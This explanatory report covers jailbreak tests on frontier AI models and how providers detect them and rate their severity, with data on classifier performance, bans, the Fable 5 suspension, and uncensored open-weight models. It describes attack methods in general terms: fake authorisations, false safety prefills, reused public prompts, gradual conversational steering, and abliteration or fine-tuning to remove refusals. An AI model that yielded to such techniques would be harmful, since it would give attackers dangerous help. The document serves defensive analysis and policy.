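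The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops new attacks for particular models. It has evaluated leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its researchers built a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had updated its safeguards after the institute's finding, so the two groups may not have faced the same defences.

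The same thing happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the security group disclose.io, quotes OpenAI's report that the institute had found "universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain", often within hours. The security company Penligent notes that the institute found them in every round of testing up to the launch on 9 July, and that its testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning they knew or could see more about the system than customers do. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July and found no such jailbreaks.

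Both results can be right. Fixed combinations of known techniques didn't break GPT-5.6 Sol, but skilled people with inside knowledge could. Most criminals fall in between, since they can adapt their prompts but don't have the institute's access. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break the strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models. This is an experienced attacker's judgement rather than a measurement, but it is probably the best available estimate of how long an outsider would need.

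Providers also search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for them in GPT-5.6, and the institute's testers still found more. Even at a dollar per GPU hour, OpenAI's search would have cost nearly 200 times what FAR.AI spent on its random search of Grok.

Claims about Fable 5 are harder to weigh. According to HEAL Security, Anthropic said outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on the model before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. Within days of the release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator said he had bypassed its safeguards using a group of cooperating AI agents. The screenshots he posted of detailed answers on hacking and drug-making are evidence that some harmful requests got through, but not that his method worked on most requests in either area.

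### Expert time before and after a provider invests

The institute's times also show how fast a provider can improve. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about 10 minutes but needed over 7 hours for the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". The 10-minute attack was a public one that his team already knew, so some of the increase came from having to invent an attack. The team had still broken every model it tried.

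Davies's team needed about 5 hours to bypass one model's safeguards for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to 5 hours.

More capable models were slightly harder to jailbreak in a public competition that Davies's team ran with the company Grey Swan AI. The team compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found that differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). This gives little support to some researchers' hope that smarter models would learn to see through jailbreaks without much special effort. Davies attributes the large improvements to deliberate investment in classifiers and in training against attacks.

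FAR.AI's results for two versions of Grok fit that explanation. Its expert found ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Davies expects attackers to keep improving and thinks defenders are "a long way from cracking it". Gleave is more optimistic about one problem. He spent a decade working on attacks of this kind and mostly thought attackers would keep the advantage, but he now believes defenders can stop models from giving detailed help with clearly harmful requests over many turns. To give that help, a model has to understand the harmful goal and work towards it through thousands of words without any monitor detecting it. He is less hopeful about requests that also have legitimate uses, including many in cybersecurity.

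### Fifteen minutes for DeepSeek, five turns for Cisco

The easiest bypass in the published tests took almost no skill. In *Security Stress Test*, another FAR.AI study, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own hosted service. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but the three attacks they then tried succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every area.

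One attack used a made-up special authorisation for the user and took 45 minutes to develop. Another placed a false safety assessment at the start of the model's own reply and took 150 minutes. The quickest took 15 minutes and succeeded every time. It reused, unchanged, a prompt that somebody had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The 15 minutes don't include the time its inventor spent on the prompt, which later users don't have to repeat.

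DeepSeek could have blocked a public prompt on its own servers, but evidently hadn't when FAR.AI tested the service. The 15 minutes therefore reflects both the model's weakness and how little DeepSeek had invested in protecting the service.

Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from the better-defended services ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Their success rates reached 88%.

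This result and FAR.AI's failure to find a universal biological jailbreak by random search came from tests too different to contradict each other. FAR.AI used fixed scripts, whereas steering a conversation normally means responding to what the model says. "Information about biological weapons" is also a broad category, and FAR.AI's judge would have rejected general or imprecise answers. The 88% is also a maximum rather than a typical result.

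| Test | Attacker | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Software or one expert combining known techniques | Detailed help with 75% of requests in an area | $58 and $278 on average for two models, none found for two others |
| Davies | Government experts looking for new attacks | A reusable jailbreak for harmful tasks that take many exchanges | 10 minutes to over 7 hours |
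| Struppek and colleagues | Researchers using simple or public prompts | A harmful answer to a request | 98–100% of requests, after 15 to 150 minutes of work |
| Constantin, on Cisco's test | Researchers steering a conversation | Information about biological weapons | Up to 88% within five turns |

The safest comparisons are between models in the same test, because even similar-looking numbers from these tests measure different things. The 98% for DeepSeek is the share of requests that a jailbreak unlocked, whereas the 77% for Grok's expert-guided combinations is the share of jailbreaks that met FAR.AI's standard. No one can convert the institute's 7 hours into a price comparable to FAR.AI's $58 either, because the hours depended on years of practice and the $58 depended on software that the team had already built.

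OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company is working with others in the industry on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Developers may find it hard to agree on ratings. Gleave says that one developer treated a universal jailbreak from FAR.AI as an emergency, while another said fixing a similar one was "not on our roadmap".

### Newer models

FAR.AI's figures date from July 2026, and the models have changed since. The clearest evidence for an autumn model is still the rise in refusals of hostile cyber prompts that OpenAI measured between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the improvement holds over longer exchanges. But a refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts doesn't measure how long an expert would need to write a new prompt that works.

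The security company F5 runs a monthly index that covers more models. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) reports that Fable 5 entered the August index at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which matches FAR.AI's ranking of those two. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* now ranks the newer Grok 4.7 High third, behind two Claude models. F5 sells security products and uses its own scoring method, so this ranking doesn't establish that Grok 4.7 would withstand FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations. If it would, the $58 cost of breaking Grok would be out of date, because it applies to a model that the developer has already replaced.

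## How can a provider detect and stop bypasses on its own servers?

A jailbreak that took an expert hours to find can stop working the next day if the provider notices it and repairs the safeguard. But a service with hundreds of millions of users receives far more messages than its staff could read, so software has to screen them first. It has to do this without blocking the nurses, students and programmers who ask about the same subjects as attackers for ordinary reasons.

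### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its safety classifiers, starting with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should allow and what it should block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted items, the classifier would block too many harmless questions about chemistry.

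A language model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers for every category. Software translates and rewords the examples and puts some in the style of known jailbreaks, and another automated system invents new attacks. The researchers add harmless messages from contractors and fine-tune a language model to tell harmful messages from harmless ones. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases of misuse.

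The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the request. The other scored the answer as the model wrote it, estimating after each token (a word or part of a word) whether the complete answer would be harmful. If a score passed a set threshold, the service stopped the answer. A later low score couldn't reverse that, so the researchers gradually changed the classifier's training to judge it by its highest score so far.

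### The threshold and the safety margin

A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, then tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed the classifiers to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on a public collection of longer conversations.

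Anthropic also blocks some requests it believes are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. For Fable 5, it sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Trial break-ins for a client, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
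| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, reading activity logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may get a request in the margin past the classifier, but a request for ransomware is further from the boundary and needs a stronger one. The margin also hinders legitimate users, especially professional penetration testers, because their ordinary work falls in a group that Fable 5 blocks.

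Anthropic used an even wider margin in biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks to the less capable model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 can now answer many more questions about symptoms and lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model. Anthropic did not report how often the new classifier catches harmful requests, saying only that it would still "generally trigger" on them.

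### Tests of the 2025 classifiers

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and 183 actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have used it in a product.

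The researchers also reran a sample of the attack prompts with different safeguards switched on. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%, so the classifiers stopped far more of these determined attacks than refusal training did.

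*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the research, describes a more practical version. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, this version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7%. It also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues add that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

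In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a model protected by classifiers for a week, and some 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. The system held for five days, but by the end four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. Participants had some advantages over real attackers, since an automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't repair the classifiers during the week.

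### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) found that the old system was weak partly because it judged requests and answers separately. Some attackers scattered parts of a harmful request through innocent text. Others got the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the question. These disguises also made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another.

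The researchers replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question, and dropped the separate answer classifier. This cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, they put a cheap check called a linear probe in front of it. As the main model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

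p = σ(w·a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. In the researchers' worked example, a probe needs about 21,000 times fewer operations per token than a small separate classifier.

During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't set it off. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then decides on those exchanges by combining the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

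The table compares four systems the researchers tested. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
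| Exchange classifier alone | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system costs far less, adding about 1% to the cost of running a model by Anthropic's estimate. The improvement in security is less certain. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. The team also changed the questions and rewards during the research, so the rounds weren't identical.

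Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The fall is only about a third when compared with the old system's rate in the 2026 table.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in the 1,700 hours of testing. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. The attack improves itself using only a service's outward responses, and CNAS considers it the strongest jailbreaking method of its kind. But an automated search like this is likely to produce many blocked requests, so a provider that examines activity across the whole account has a better chance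 of noticing it.

### Why a single flag proves little

Because misuse is rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier flags are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier detects 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

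- Malicious requests flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Harmless requests flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flag in 100 is correct. Perfect detection would add just one more correct flag. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

A provider can tolerate these numbers if a flag only blocks a message, because the 10,000 people affected only have to reword a question or accept an answer from a weaker model. If each flag led to a ban, the provider would lose up to 10,000 innocent customers and catch at most 99 malicious ones.

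Several flags on the same account are much better evidence than a single flag. Suppose the 10 million requests come from a million accounts that send ten each, and ten of those accounts send all 100 malicious requests. If false alarms occur at random, about 45 innocent accounts will get two or more flags, but the expected number with three or more is only 0.12. All ten malicious accounts will almost certainly get at least three.

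A rule based on repeated flags also singles out people who work on sensitive subjects, because false alarms aren't random. A virologist, for example, may set off the same classifier every day, so someone still has to look at what the account was doing. An attacker can also spread work over many accounts to keep each one below the limit.

To review past activity, a provider has to keep records of it. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic concedes that this has "real costs for us with customers". Keeping the data also strengthens the privacy argument for running a downloaded model.

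### Bans, vetted customers and bounties

A banned user can try to open another account or buy one. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes Storm-1152, a criminal business in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them along with tools for getting past sign-up checks. These weren't specifically AI accounts, but they show how large the trade in fake accounts can become. Microsoft seized the group's infrastructure in 2023 and reports that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%.

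A banned user can open a new account, use a stolen one, switch to another provider or download a model. Identity checks make opening a new account harder because the user needs somebody else's documents. They do little to stop the use of stolen accounts, whose owners have already passed the check.

Providers can block the most dangerous abilities for everyone except vetted customers. Anthropic does this by offering the same underlying model in two forms, Fable for general use and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, for approved partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company kept this division for version 5.1 in September. Anthropic also has a verification programme that gives life scientists models with looser biology safeguards. Vetting lets specialists do work that a classifier would otherwise block, but it also makes approved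 accounts more attractive to thieves and probably favours people at established institutions over students and independent researchers.

Bug bounties help providers find weaknesses before criminals use them. The programme that Sharma and colleagues describe tested Anthropic's classifiers and also exposed a mistake in how the company had connected them to the model, which let the service release up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had flagged harmful content. Anthropic paid participants $95,000 in total. When a later programme ended in May 2025, Anthropic moved its participants to a new invitation-only programme for Claude Opus 4. The company also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks seen on public websites.

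Providers also publish threat reports about misuse they have caught. Google, for example, described a hacker who pretended to be playing in a security contest, so other companies could watch for that pretext. Criminals can learn the same trick from a published report, so providers usually have to leave out some detail. Anthropic has promised to send its reports to the US government before it publishes them.

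### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Lawsuits can reach people whom a ban doesn't stop. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, operated. Members used login details that customers had accidentally exposed online to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services would do and resold the access with instructions for producing forbidden content. What buyers made included sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

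Some members of the group built the tools, others adapted and sold them, and the customers made the images. Closing one stolen account would have done little harm to the business as long as the sellers had more keys.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that was central to the operation. When the case became public in January 2025, members discussed who the unnamed defendants might be, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members. Others posted the lawyers' personal information online. In February Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

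Microsoft says the seizure cut off the group's income and acted as a deterrent. The messages show that members were alarmed, but not how many gave up. Microsoft's later list of its cybercrime cases mentions arrests or prison sentences in some other cases but none in this one. Microsoft's proposed amended complaint also describes a defendant's tool for using Google's cloud with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. A court order that protects one provider may therefore leave the sellers with other services to exploit.

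### The suspension of Fable 5

The most disruptive response to a jailbreak so far came from the US government. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, US officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with senior officials. The reports also mentioned worries about unauthorised Chinese access.

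Anthropic and the administration argued on 12 June before the government issued an export-control order. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received the order, which covered every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. To comply, it suspended both models for everyone.

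In a letter that Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials also believed the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic replied that the bypass had shown nothing special. In its tests, several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could find the flaws Amazon had reported, and all eight models tested could write the same demonstration code. In its statement on the day of the order, the company described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws.

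These tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were harmless, but they don't show what the same technique might have found in harder software. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* suggests that officials were worried about future jailbreaks, because Amazon's report had convinced them that more serious ones were close. They had some reason to worry, since according to CNAS, Fable 5's model card disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

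For Fable 5's return, Anthropic added a classifier that sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but that rate gives little indication of how it would handle a new technique. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, the extra false alarms during coding made the product worse for honest programmers and added little safety.

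On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, more than 100 of them according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

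Christopher Padilla, a former US export-control official, said on LinkedIn that the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical evidence. The order also suited the problem poorly, because a jailbreak works the same way whatever the user's nationality.

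### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four measures and adds up the results:

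- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond tools they could already use.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to repair the safeguard.

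Anthropic illustrates the first measure with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique in that report would probably also score zero, so the scale would have supported Anthropic's side in its argument with the government.

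CNAS had proposed its own criteria on 26 June, before Anthropic published its scale. The two overlap a good deal.

| What an assessor needs to know | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help it unlocks? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How hard is it to turn into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate measure |
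| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it keep working in long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate measure | Depth |

CNAS's depth measure is important because a serious attack can take hundreds of exchanges. Anthropic's separate measure of effort is also useful because some powerful jailbreaks work only for people who are very skilled at prompting.

The draft has other weaknesses. Because it adds the scores together, a jailbreak that provides little extra capability can earn more points for being public and easy to use, even though it may contribute little to a real attack. The discoverability score can change overnight, because a technique scores zero while a trusted researcher keeps it secret but gets the maximum once somebody posts it. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model also has a commercial reason to find that they add little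 capability. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism.

CNAS wants the government to make the assessment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and variations on it, and judge the severity. The response could range from a routine fix to identity checks or, in the worst cases, closing public access. Government assessment would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but the Fable 5 dispute suggests that officials would also have to share their evidence. Anthropic complained on 12 June that it had received only a verbal account of the jailbreak it was supposed to fix.

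### Reporting jailbreaks safely

Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish. Jailbreaks are harder to handle this way because a retrained classifier may still miss a reworded version of the same attack, whereas a software patch can remove a specific error. The technique may also work on other companies' models, so publishing it after one provider has fixed its own could expose the rest.

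Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty website, where researchers can privately submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The company is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it promises to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class. It says it will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards so that officials can test them.

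Under CNAS's proposal, government testers would try each reported jailbreak on models from across the industry and decide when and how to make it public. A slow process could delay useful warnings, and the proposal depends on companies acting on what they learn. DeepSeek, for example, hadn't acted on the public prompt that FAR.AI reused.

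## How are safeguards removed from downloaded models, and how common is it?

A provider that learns of a jailbreak can retrain a classifier or close an account, but neither step affects someone who has downloaded a model and altered its weights so that it stops refusing. Most people who want such a model don't have to alter one themselves, because others have already published thousands.

### Why refusal is easy to remove

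Refusal training comes after pretraining and changes comparatively little in the model. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) cites research suggesting that the weights critical to safety make up only about 3% of the total and are largely separate from those that make the model useful. Young also cites a study in which training a model to avoid toxic language left the ability in place and taught the model to bypass it. Someone who can change the weights can therefore undo the refusals without rebuilding the rest of the model.

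One of the two main ways to remove safeguards from a downloaded model is fine-tuning, which uses further examples to train the model to answer requests rather than refuse them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes a team that used 2024 technology to undo most of the safety training in a model with 70 billion weights for under $200.

The other method is abliteration, which edits the weights directly. It builds on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that, in many chat models, a single pattern of internal activity largely determines whether the model refuses. Editing the weights to suppress this pattern also suppresses refusals, while leaving most other behaviour unchanged. Researchers still disagree about whether one pattern fully explains refusal, but the edit often works anyway. It used to require a specialist, but Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company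 Alice, said in the NPR report carried by WYSU that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it.

Newer models aren't reliably better than older ones at resisting the removal of their safeguards. Young edited older and newer models from the same developers and gave them 972 harmful prompts. After one family of edits, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from about 1 percentage point below their predecessors' to 37 points above. After a different kind of edit, they ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. Google's Gemma-4-31B refused 89.3% of the prompts before any editing, 90.1% after one edit and 0.6% after another, so a developer who had tried only the first edit might have thought the model was robust. Young ran most edits only once, and repeat runs on two small models typically shifted the refusal rate by about 9 points, so the smaller differences between generations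 mean little.

Someone who removes a model's safeguards by altering its weights has to succeed only once, whereas a jailbreak has to work again in each new conversation. Later users need no skill to get around the safeguards, because the altered model answers plain requests. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes numerous open-weight models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards or to perform harmful tasks.

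### Sokhansanj's survey of Hugging Face

Sokhansanj studied how many altered models people had published and whether they actually stopped refusing. The search covered models on Hugging Face up to 9 September 2025 with words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "abliterated" in their names, tags or descriptions. Removing duplicates and systems that don't generate text left 8,608 repositories (the pages where people publish a model's files) from 1,303 accounts.

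Hugging Face had recorded about 43.1 million downloads of these models, with no figures for 837 of the models. One ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba had 38.4 million. The five most popular accounts received 60.6% of the downloads of modified models, and the top 20 received 85.8%. (The study's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, or about 65 accounts, but the detailed results make clear that it means five.) These figures don't show how many people used the models. Someone who runs a model on a freshly rented machine every day may add a download each time, while a copy passed between friends adds none.

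Testing all 8,608 altered models would have taken too much computing power, so Sokhansanj chose 20, using software that favoured large and recent models from different families. He compared these with five unaltered models. Each model received 50 requests, which DeepSeek R1 had drafted and Sokhansanj had edited by hand. Nearly all the requests contained no jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified the answers. In a sample of 300 answers, its judgement of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time.

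The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The unaltered average would have been about 14% without a DeepSeek model that complied with 39%. For harmful instructions, such as writing a phishing script, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the study's overall result for altered models as 74.1%, a figure from an earlier preprint.

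Compliance didn't consistently depend on size. A model with about 14 billion weights came sixth, ahead of many larger ones. Sokhansanj thinks the method of alteration and the training examples matter more, which is plausible, but 20 models altered in different ways are too few to reveal a modest effect of size. The study also didn't test any model with fewer than about 14 billion weights, so it didn't cover the most common size in the whole collection, about 8 billion, though the result may well hold there too.

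The 80% isn't a rate of dangerous help either. Sokhansanj wrote some of the requests to test compliance with European and Chinese rules, so "unsafe" included a poem praising Tibetan independence and a post questioning the Chinese Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution, both of which many people would want a model to write.

### What "compliance" leaves out

Sokhansanj counted an answer as compliant if the model fulfilled all or part of the request. Nobody checked whether the instructions in the answers would have worked, so a wrong answer could score as well as a correct one.

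In Young's main comparison, a separate classifier judged about three quarters of the answers harmful when the edited models didn't refuse. The other quarter apparently wouldn't have been much use to someone with bad intentions. About two thirds of the answers that weren't refusals were also incomplete because they reached the test's length limit.

Removing refusals doesn't teach a model anything, so its original ability still limits the help it can give. In one experiment that Young cites, an alteration raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, altered coding models complied with requests to put flaws into software, but their success depended on their size. Size may therefore affect how useful an altered model's help is much more than whether it complies.

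This is why the most capable open-weight models matter more than the number of small uncensored ones. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested GLM-5.3, a Z.AI model that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in separate tests, complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its restrictions. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and reports that the same attacks failed on its own protected models. They also note that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

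### How much ability the alteration costs

In most measurements, removing a model's refusals lowers its test scores by a few percentage points or less. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), researchers removed refusals from six models with 8 to 32 billion weights and gave each 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Four scores rose slightly, one fell by 0.2 points, and the sixth changed the most, falling from 74.7% to 72.6%.

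Young tested 42 edited models on knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. Their average scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Some edited models that others had already published refused fewer prompts and lost little ability. One of these, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, refused 1.4% of the harmful prompts, compared with 89.9% for the original and 14.0% for Young's best attempt, and its average score stayed within a point of the original's.

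Removing safeguards can lower a model's scores on some tests more than on others. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that scores changed by at most one point on three standard tests but fell by 7.1 points on TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. Perhaps contradicting a popular belief and refusing a request rely on some of the same mechanisms, though the experiment didn't establish the cause.

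An alteration can also badly damage a model. One edit designed to suppress more refusals in Gemma-4-31B cut its average score by 21.4 points and its score on a coding test by 53. A downloader can discard a damaged copy and try another, so the averages for popular copies probably matter more than the worst case. But these tests mostly use short, self-contained tasks, and small losses could add up when a model works through a long project as an agent.

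Sokhansanj concluded that users can remove refusals without making models less capable. The survey's own evidence was thin, mainly low rates of nonsense (2.6%) and errors (0.6%) in the altered models' answers. The later benchmark results support the conclusion fairly well for ordinary tasks.

### Counting uncensored models

NPR reports that Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026. Other counts from the same period are hard to compare because they measure different things.

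10a Labs, a security research company, found 17,727 repositories through a keyword search. An AI classifier discarded 30% of them as irrelevant, leaving 12,360, but no human checked its decisions. Of the remaining repositories, 3,471 were original uncensored models, 8,164 were compressed copies of already altered models, 547 were blends of several models, and 178 were sets of training data. The total could therefore be reported as about 3,500 or about 12,000, depending on what is counted.

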